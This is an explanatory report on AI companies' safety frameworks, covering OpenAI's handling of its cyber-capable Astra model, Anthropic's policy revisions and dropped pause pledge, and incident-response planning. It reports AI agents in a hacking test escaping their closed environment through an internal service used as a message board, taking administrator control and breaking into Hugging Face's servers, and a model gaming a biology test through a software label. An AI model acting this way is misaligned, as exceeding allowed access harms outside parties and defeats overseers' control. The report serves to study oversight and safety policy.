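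Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could resume. Once it appeared that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI applied its strictest security to all work on the model and began monitoring every use of it with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. On 18 August, much of the work on Astra was still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the secure systems first.

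OpenAI also said that it needed a broader approach than its framework provided. The framework's requirements for High models deal mostly with release and large-scale internal use, but the model that breached Hugging Face was taking a test. OpenAI has since adopted a more exact rule for training and testing. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the model's work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

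**28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra three weeks after the first warning, once it had put the new security requirements in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Restarting the large run was probably the most important decision in the sequence, since the run could produce a more capable model than the one that had caused the alarm. OpenAI did not name any outside body that had reviewed the decision.

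### How strong was the evidence that Astra was Critical?

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran the first two tests in this table.

| What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Complete long, realistic attacks at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
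| Break through software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Work out how programs function without seeing their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

These scores show rapid progress, but a model can improve greatly and still be below the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a test of known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs code from websites, perhaps partly because it had seen some of those flaws in training. In one case it failed to use the flaw it had been given, remembered a different one, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best result on it was 31.5%.

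The most relevant tests used real, well-protected products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without contributing ideas. After 29 hours, it had broken into a browser using previously unknown flaws. The experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they had Astra try again on that release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system and took full control within 12 hours.

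OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" such systems, and the system card describes complete successes against two. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone who wanted fewer restrictions on the model's release could have used these results to argue that Astra was still only High. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which is some evidence that it was not just looking for the most convenient reading. But Astra's ability to break into a current browser by itself would have been alarming under either rating.

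On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute reported that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well protected, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

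The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Testing without safeguards was the right choice, since a threshold is supposed to describe what a model can do before anyone restricts it. The extra access is a more serious limitation, because gaining access is often a large part of an attack. Even so, it is hard to see how a company could have justified the lower rating after this result.

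### Who decided that Astra was safe enough

OpenAI's safeguards had to address the risk that people would use Astra to attack well-protected systems and the risk that Astra would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. The second risk existed inside OpenAI as well as after release.

For the first danger, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and limited its most advanced abilities to approved users. In tests with known jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters would have to catch many of the rest. Four private companies also tried to get past the full set of safeguards, knowing more about how they worked than a normal user would. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and the company says it has since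 added defences against them.

For the second, OpenAI planted tempting targets around very hard hacking tasks, which a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to do so in 55% of cases, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that such a result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in other settings.

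The Safety Advisory Group recommended that OpenAI treat the safeguards as sufficient, and the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints) agreed. Leadership also chooses the group's members and can make decisions without the group, though the company's board can reverse those decisions. The system card contains only a summary of the internal report that informed the decision about the safeguards, because some details could help attackers.

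Outsiders saw parts of this work before the release. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily people could oversee Astra's reasoning, but did not have time to do everything it wanted. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

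### Would the companies have done this anyway?

Both companies judged their own models, and they may have judged them differently in cases the public never heard about. OpenAI's ability to judge its models well is also in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, a few weeks before Astra's results. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

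No one can observe what OpenAI would have done with Astra if it had never written a framework. One of its models had just broken into another company's systems, which was a strong reason to tighten security with or without a framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented its new measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply as a reaction to the breach. Both explanations could be true, and either would have led to much the same steps.

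The risk of losing staff may also have mattered. The head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If he is right, a company with the same employees but no framework might also have slowed down.

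Anthropic, whose policy had no cyber threshold, offers a rough comparison. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, but the company said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. One would expect this difference if thresholds affect what companies do, but the two incidents were not equally serious. Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic then delayed its next model in November without saying that a threshold required it to, so companies can also slow down for other reasons.

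The main evidence for the framework's influence is in the details of OpenAI's response. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, which the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also applied its strictest security to the type of model that the threshold describes, even though Astra had played no part in the breach. A company reacting only to the breach would have had less reason to single out Astra. The framework also let outsiders compare OpenAI's tests with a definition of "Critical" that the company had published more than a year earlier. I think the most plausible reading is that the breach created much of the urgency and the framework influenced where OpenAI focused its response.

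### Acting on "cannot rule out"

In all three cases, the company acted before it had shown that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below its threshold, OpenAI's models were only approaching High in biology, and Astra's rating came 25 days after the first restrictions. In practice, each company acted when it could no longer argue confidently that the model was below the threshold. A framework that covers only confirmed crossings leaves staff to improvise when they are most likely to need a rule.

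The uncertainty lasted much longer in biology than in cybersecurity. Testers can let a model attack a real browser in a laboratory and see within days whether it gets in. Tests of biological weapons risk have to be indirect, so the answer may stay unclear for years. A company can therefore treat a cyber precaution as a short emergency measure, but it needs biological safeguards that it can keep in place indefinitely.

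Precaution also depends on tests, which can fail in unexpected ways. OpenAI recently retired a biology test in which the model had to identify proteins that would bind to a target, without knowing how many of the candidates would work. Some versions of the model worked out that only one would, because a label in the test's software contained the words "single_true". Scores alone would not have revealed this, but staff discovered it by reading what the models wrote while they worked.

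### Days to restrict, months to prepare

A company can restrict access to a model within a day, but building safeguards that allow the model's release takes longer. Anthropic spent at least eight months preparing for ASL-3. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning, but it was extending filters it had built for earlier models and had begun to secure its research systems after the July breach.

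These times greatly affect how early a company has to act. With tests every three months and ability doubling every 3.6 months, a company that needs eight months to prepare and keeps developing more capable models meanwhile has to set its trigger at about 12% of the danger level. If most of the work is already done and it needs only one month, the trigger can rise to 46%. Hacking ability may grow at a different rate from ability on METR's software tasks, but preparing early would still allow a higher trigger.

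OpenAI had about six months' notice in cybersecurity. It released its first High model in February 2026, and in early August it could not rule out Critical capability. If it had started writing a Critical standard in February, it could have had one ready for Astra. Instead, it was still defining its security requirements after the warning.

OpenAI is preparing earlier for the Critical threshold in biology, which Astra did not reach. It has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, is working through four scenarios, and has begun to list possible safeguards. It has also replaced some of its tests and asked 14 outside experts to help set the scores that should cause concern.

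Outside checks were the slowest part of the process. The UK AI Security Institute published its test of Astra's hacking ability almost three months after the release, and by then OpenAI had a newer version for the institute to test as well. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than fix the length of a delay in advance. Outside testers need enough time too, but OpenAI's framework provides for outside tests of a model's abilities only when the company thinks deeper testing is warranted and such tests are "available and feasible". A firmer promise would be to wait for an outside result before releasing any model that might be Critical.

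## How the plans are revised, and the pause pledge Anthropic dropped

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, but Astra reached one before the update. Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) much more often, and did so eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. One of those revisions removed Anthropic's promise to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, which many readers had thought was the main point of the policy.

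### How a company changes its plan

Anthropic's board must approve every change to the policy, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic keeps old versions on a public web page, each with its date and a short explanation of what changed. For smaller revisions it usually adds a redline, a copy with every deletion and insertion marked.

These records are least helpful for the largest change, version 3.0. The page lists no redline for it, and Anthropic gave it only two sentences in the policy's changelog, less than it wrote about a change to one footnote in version 2.2. Anthropic explained the rewrite at length in a separate announcement, but readers who want to know exactly what was removed must compare the old and new policies line by line.

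Small revisions can take only weeks. Anthropic published versions 3.1 to 3.4 within five months of version 3.0. Version 3.0 was a rewrite and took a year. Karnofsky, who led it, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he first pushed for it in February 2025. He cites the long effort as evidence that Anthropic can't revise its promises whenever it likes.

California's law requires a yearly review, which is not frequent enough by itself. If models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between reviews. A company therefore also needs to name the events that will trigger a review, such as an incident, a test becoming too easy, or a model approaching a threshold.

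### Corrections, clarifications and weakenings

A correction fixes a rule that was wrong about a danger or about what tests can measure. A clarification settles what an unclear rule means. A weakening lets the company do something riskier than the old rule allowed. Companies don't label their changes this way, so the table's last column is an interpretation.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Kind of change |
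|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for automated AI research; replaces fixed tests and a fixed buffer with general requirements | Addition; corrections that also loosen the rules |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping modest state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Addition and weakening |
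| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Weakening |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the implied promise to pause; adds Roadmaps and Risk Reports | Weakening and additions |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defines the research threshold more clearly | Clarification |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Addition |
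| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Correction, by Anthropic's account |

One correction concerned models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. In version 1.0, this ability triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made it a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned about the danger, and that it no longer thought models at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards. This loosened the rule, but people outside the company had shifted their views in a similar direction. METR's Painter, for example, came to see automated research as the more important turning point, and version 2.0 added a threshold for it.

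Version 3.1 clarifies the research threshold, which a model crossed in version 3.0 if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic confirmed that it meant the speed. Doubling productivity can raise the speed by much less. If half of a research project consists of waiting for computers, researchers who do the other half twice as fast shorten the project by only a quarter, which makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Anyone who had understood the threshold as a measure of productivity would therefore find the clarified rule looser, although Anthropic says the substance hardly changed.

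Version 2.2 is the clearest weakening. The ASL-3 security standard had covered threats from insiders, explicitly excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It took effect eight days before Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 safeguards were active.

Anthropic called this revision minor. It argued that the biological catastrophe ASL-3 is mainly meant to prevent becomes more likely if large numbers of people can use a model without its filters. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. This argument is reasonable, but a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unfiltered model at once. Karnofsky also considered protection against such insiders unrealistic in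 the time available. If Anthropic had already had that protection, it would have had little reason to change the footnote that week. For any revision, it is useful to ask whether the company would have made it if it had already met the old requirement.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision was similarly mixed. It cut the framework's four risk levels to the two that lead to decisions, High and Critical. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework and said it would handle it through other policies. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, as long as it acknowledged the change publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic had widened a similar clause six months earlier.

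### What version 3.0 changed

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept all the safeguards it was already using but changed what it promised to do about more capable models. The table draws on a comparison by GovAI.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
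| Planning ahead | Required safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Protecting weights against states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that could do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic would explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of misalignment to an acceptable level | No threshold at this level |
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated research; cyberattacks under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research; sabotage by AI |
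| Public documents | Reports on particular models' abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on all released models and some internal ones; a Roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic gave no reason in the policy for dropping nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have decided they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, that conclusion soon looked doubtful for cyberattacks, because less than two months later Mythos Preview showed how well a model could break into a network.

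Version 3.0 also added a promise that applies even in a close race. If a rival adopts a safeguard that is clearly better than Anthropic's and costs about the same or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. GovAI valued this promise because it could make companies compete to be safer.

### The escape clause

Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. METR had suggested in 2023 that such policies include an escape clause, and Anthropic put one in a footnote to its first policy. According to GovAI, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a malicious developer's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

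In October 2024, Anthropic made the clause much wider. The company could now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate AI.

Anthropic could probably have used this wider clause in many close races, so version 3.0 changed the default more than it changed what Anthropic was free to do. The old policy required Anthropic to keep strong safeguards unless a rival's carelessness gave it a reason to relax them. Anthropic may now proceed with weaker ones unless it has a clear lead or strong evidence that its rivals are being careful. The difference is greatest when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which Karnofsky says is very hard to find out. It can now continue in that situation, whereas the old policy required it to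 stop.

### Why a lone pause might make things worse

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if it stopped alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

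To illustrate the argument, suppose a careful company and a careless one are about equally advanced. The table gives an invented probability of catastrophe for each combination of their choices.

| | Careless company pauses | Careless company continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company pauses** | 5% | 25% |
| **Careful company continues** | 12% | 20% |

The world is safest if both companies pause. If the careless one continues, the careful one reduces the danger by continuing too, because it can study the most advanced models and get other companies to copy its precautions. For example, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

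A promise to pause could still be worth making if it persuaded the careless company to pause too. Suppose that company never pauses first, but has a probability *p* of pausing if the careful one does. The risk if the careful company pauses is 25% − (20% × *p*), compared with 20% if both companies continue. Pausing lowers the risk only if *p* is greater than 25%.

Karnofsky thinks this probability is low. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he therefore rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather stop together but each fears the other will carry on. A promise might reassure a company that is racing out of fear, but it wouldn't stop these companies, because they want to win.

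The top right number is just as debatable. One of Karnofsky's critics argued in 2023 that a safety-minded company makes its rivals move faster. If so, the careful company's departure might reduce the danger even if the careless company continued. If the number were 18% instead of 25%, the careful company should pause whatever its rival does. Nobody has measured whether a company like Anthropic makes the race safer or more dangerous, and Anthropic's staff and investors have a strong interest in believing it makes the race safer.

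### The pressure not to declare a threshold

Karnofsky also objected to the promise's effect inside Anthropic. A company that has to pause when it declares that a model has crossed a threshold has a good reason not to declare it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure and didn't want to work under it.

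On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this threshold with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the lower threshold and a higher one with a single threshold close to the higher one.

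In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold. According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own if it had declared that a model had passed the higher threshold. The November statement doesn't exactly match that condition, because Anthropic has since reworded the threshold and was describing its overall progress. It might also have used the escape clause. Still, the old promise would probably have become very hard to keep within nine months of Anthropic dropping it.

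This sequence fits Karnofsky's theory that companies are more candid when candour does them less harm. But Anthropic made the statement in a filing for investors, and companies have legal reasons not to mislead investors whatever their safety policy requires. The sequence also fits the critics' suspicion that Anthropic dropped the promise because it foresaw what keeping it would require. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly confirms this, since he saw no plausible way to meet the higher requirements in time without a pause or something close to one.

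### When promises direct work to the wrong place

The old requirements were also hard to work towards. Karnofsky says the goals for ASL-4 were so daunting and abstract that staff seemed to have two choices: try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make small security improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He also fears that people who find a rule unreasonable will satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose.

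Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it set goals that were difficult but achievable. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record.

That is a sensible way to get more work out of people, and it helps explain why Anthropic could finish some of its Roadmap goals early. But it works poorly for deciding whether a model is safe enough, because the danger isn't any smaller when a company can do less about it.

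Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one based on what they could do and one based on what would make the risk low. He also doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he predicts that other companies would instead have learned that they could abandon such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

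### People who had relied on the promise

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on his essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic employees told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Other critics wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specific examples.

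The same commenter had told people that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. The commenter thought no AI company could protect itself against state-backed hackers so soon. They say that almost every Anthropic employee they spoke to dismissed the prediction, and several told them to defer to the company's security experts.

The prediction came true, which supports the complaint that a plan doesn't constrain a company that can change it as soon as it becomes burdensome. Someone who ignored the policy and asked only what Anthropic could manage would have forecast the outcome better than someone who relied on the policy's text. The promise still had some effect before Anthropic removed it, because the company built the ASL-3 safeguards, but these were manageable.

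Bowman wanted a policy that would keep a company safe even under a leader who thought the danger was nonsense. Karnofsky doesn't think this was ever a good goal, because nobody understands the risks well enough to write rules that are both detailed and sensible. He relies on employees who take the policy seriously and on outsiders who compare what companies publish. That may work well at Anthropic while such employees have influence there, but it protects the public much less if they leave, or if a company never had any.

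Karnofsky also writes that he doesn't believe any frontier AI company will slow down significantly because of this sort of policy, so he sees little harm in admitting it. OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence against him, since it held back work on Astra when the model seemed close to the Critical threshold, though only for a few weeks. Despite the fear that others would copy Anthropic's retreat, OpenAI's framework still contained its promise to halt development when Astra reached the threshold. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, and it isn't yet clear whether it will keep that promise.

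### A mixed verdict and a hostile one

Two researchers at GovAI disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have damaged the company's reputation and perhaps led regulators to step in, and a Risk Report that admits to a high risk won't provoke the same reaction. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they believed that dropping the pledge mattered less than it seemed to.

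They compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little to the risk. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer something else.

GovAI's suggestions for improving the new policy are harder to dismiss, because they depend little on what rivals do. Anthropic could commit to a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, and require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability. GovAI also thinks that if Anthropic believes companies can't solve the problem alone, it should press harder for regulation.

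The most public criticism came nine months later, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, when a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. In the statement, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

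The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They may have signed for very different reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many wanted the old promise back. It does show that the new policy had not restored trust in Anthropic among many of the people who follow the company most closely.

### Six weeks, by choice

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest. This was a small part of what its old policy might have required. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

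Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

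Anthropic didn't cite any rule that required these steps. Version 3.1 of the RSP had only clarified that the company was free to pause whenever it thought it should. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

Karnofsky had warned in February that a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. No such harm was obvious on the day, when Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But a six-week delay to one training run is much milder than the pause he was discussing, and a summer of incidents had made people more worried about AI. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption,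 so it is unclear what investors were responding to.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of how much the delay slowed AI down. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study the waiting period, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed for the whole industry.

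| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
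| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates that effect. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because Anthropic would repeat it with each new AI model. But staff can keep using the previous AI model while they wait, and it is only slightly worse. All the figures come from the same forecasting model, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates isn't independent confirmation.

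Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a six-week delay could use up most of a two-month lead while postponing dangerous AI by only a few days. Anthropic gave much the same trade-off as its reason for dropping the promise. The delay may still be worth more than those few days, because its purpose was to have better security in place before the new model exists, which could prevent a theft.

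Lifland's group welcomed Anthropic's steps but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was much harsher about the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another thought employees would expose a fake delay, which is plausible but leaves the public dependent on their willingness to speak out.

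The episode gives some support to Karnofsky's case for discretion. Anthropic gave up time in a close race when no promise required it to, which counts against the criticism that it will slow down only when forced. But it also chose a delay it could tolerate. The old promise was meant for a harder case, in which the safeguards aren't ready and a rival is about to take the lead. The six-week delay in November is no evidence of what Anthropic would do in that case.

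Anthropic will soon have to decide whether its six-week delay has been long enough. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company could make that decision easier to check without promising to pause in every future race. Before training begins, it could publish the standard that its security and alignment have to meet, and ask its embedded evaluators to say whether the standard has been met. It could also write the 14-day wait, which it now describes as an experiment, into the RSP. It could still drop the wait later, but it would have to get the board's approval and publish the change.

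## Plans for incidents, and rehearsing them

No incident forced Anthropic to delay its next model, so the company could choose when to act. When a model is already causing harm, staff may have only hours to respond, and the people who normally make big decisions may be asleep. An incident-response plan sets out in advance who will do what.

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams adapted plans for incidents from cybersecurity, where such plans are routine. They wrote for companies that keep control of access to their models, and they expected tests before release to miss some dangers.

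### From the first alert to the final review

A company can learn of a problem from its own monitoring, from repeat tests of a released model, from users or from the news. Monitoring produces false alarms, and staff who see too many of them stop treating alerts as emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some of a model's answers, and a high one for shutting the model down.

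Whoever receives an alert has to work out whether it is real and rate its severity, for instance as low, medium, high or critical. The rating is useful only if the plan specifies what follows from it, such as whom to wake and how long they have to decide.

The plan also has to name the people who can shut a model down without asking anyone. O'Brien and colleagues give an invented example in which, at one in the morning, a released model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. Once users mark more than 3% of answers unsatisfactory, an automatic limit suspends access for everyone except essential customers. By five, the security team has concluded that the system was broken into, but doesn't know who or what did it. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down. The team later discovers that the model itself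 was responsible.

Toyota gave this kind of authority to every worker on its production line, any of whom could pull a cord to stop the line. An AI company could give the same authority to engineers who watch training runs and tests. A needless stop usually wastes only time and computing power, so it makes sense to make stopping easy and restarting hard.

A full shutdown is often unnecessary. A company can also:

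- block particular users, or admit only approved ones;
- limit how often people can use the model;
- restrict its abilities, for example by filtering its answers;
- forbid risky uses, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.

If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for instance, the company might restrict the model to customers whose work is critical to safety and move everyone else to the previous one. This doesn't work if the previous model may have the same fault. In the night-time example, the company doesn't bring back an earlier model until it has checked that model for the same behaviour.

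Staff should save records before they repair anything, because repairs can destroy the evidence. They also have to tell customers, starting with those an interruption would endanger, and warn other developers whose models may share the fault. The review afterwards should find the cause and explain why the company didn't foresee it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest inviting auditors or even competitors, who know enough about the technology to notice mistakes.

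### Why it is hard to withdraw a model

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it. Withdrawing an established model can break customers' products and drive those customers to a rival, and in some industries people could die because of an interruption. A company can therefore easily justify waiting for more evidence, because it has good reasons to wait as well as selfish ones.

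Companies can remove some of these obstacles before release. The table draws mainly on suggestions by O'Brien and colleagues.

| Obstacle | What a company can arrange beforehand |
|---|---|
| Customers depend on the model | A backup for safety-critical customers, such as an older model, ordinary software or people |
| Contracts guarantee the service | An exception for dangerous models |
| Customers will want refunds | Terms fixed in advance, so that the cost doesn't sway the decision |
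| Rivals will take the customers | Industry rules on when to withdraw a model |
| Partners run their own copies | A shared shutdown procedure and a record of every copy |
| Strangers have copied the weights | Nothing reliable |

The problem in the last row can affect a company even if its own weights are safe. In another invented example, one company's weights leak and people use the leaked model to get past a second company's filters. The second company can't repair its filters fast enough, so it has to withdraw its model.

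Money is the hardest obstacle to plan for, which is partly why Bowman wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause. Even if a company's contracts allow it to stop serving customers, it still loses the revenue.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. It had turned off some of its usual protections and given the models no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

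The models worked as agents, taking many actions without human direction. Agents that were stuck used an internal service meant for software packages as a message board, and found a way through it to the internet. They then looked for the answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

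The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The dates when the agents entered and left Hugging Face's main systems come from Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed |
| 27 June | Searched OpenAI's research network for openings | OpenAI staff received an alert, traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
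| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access |
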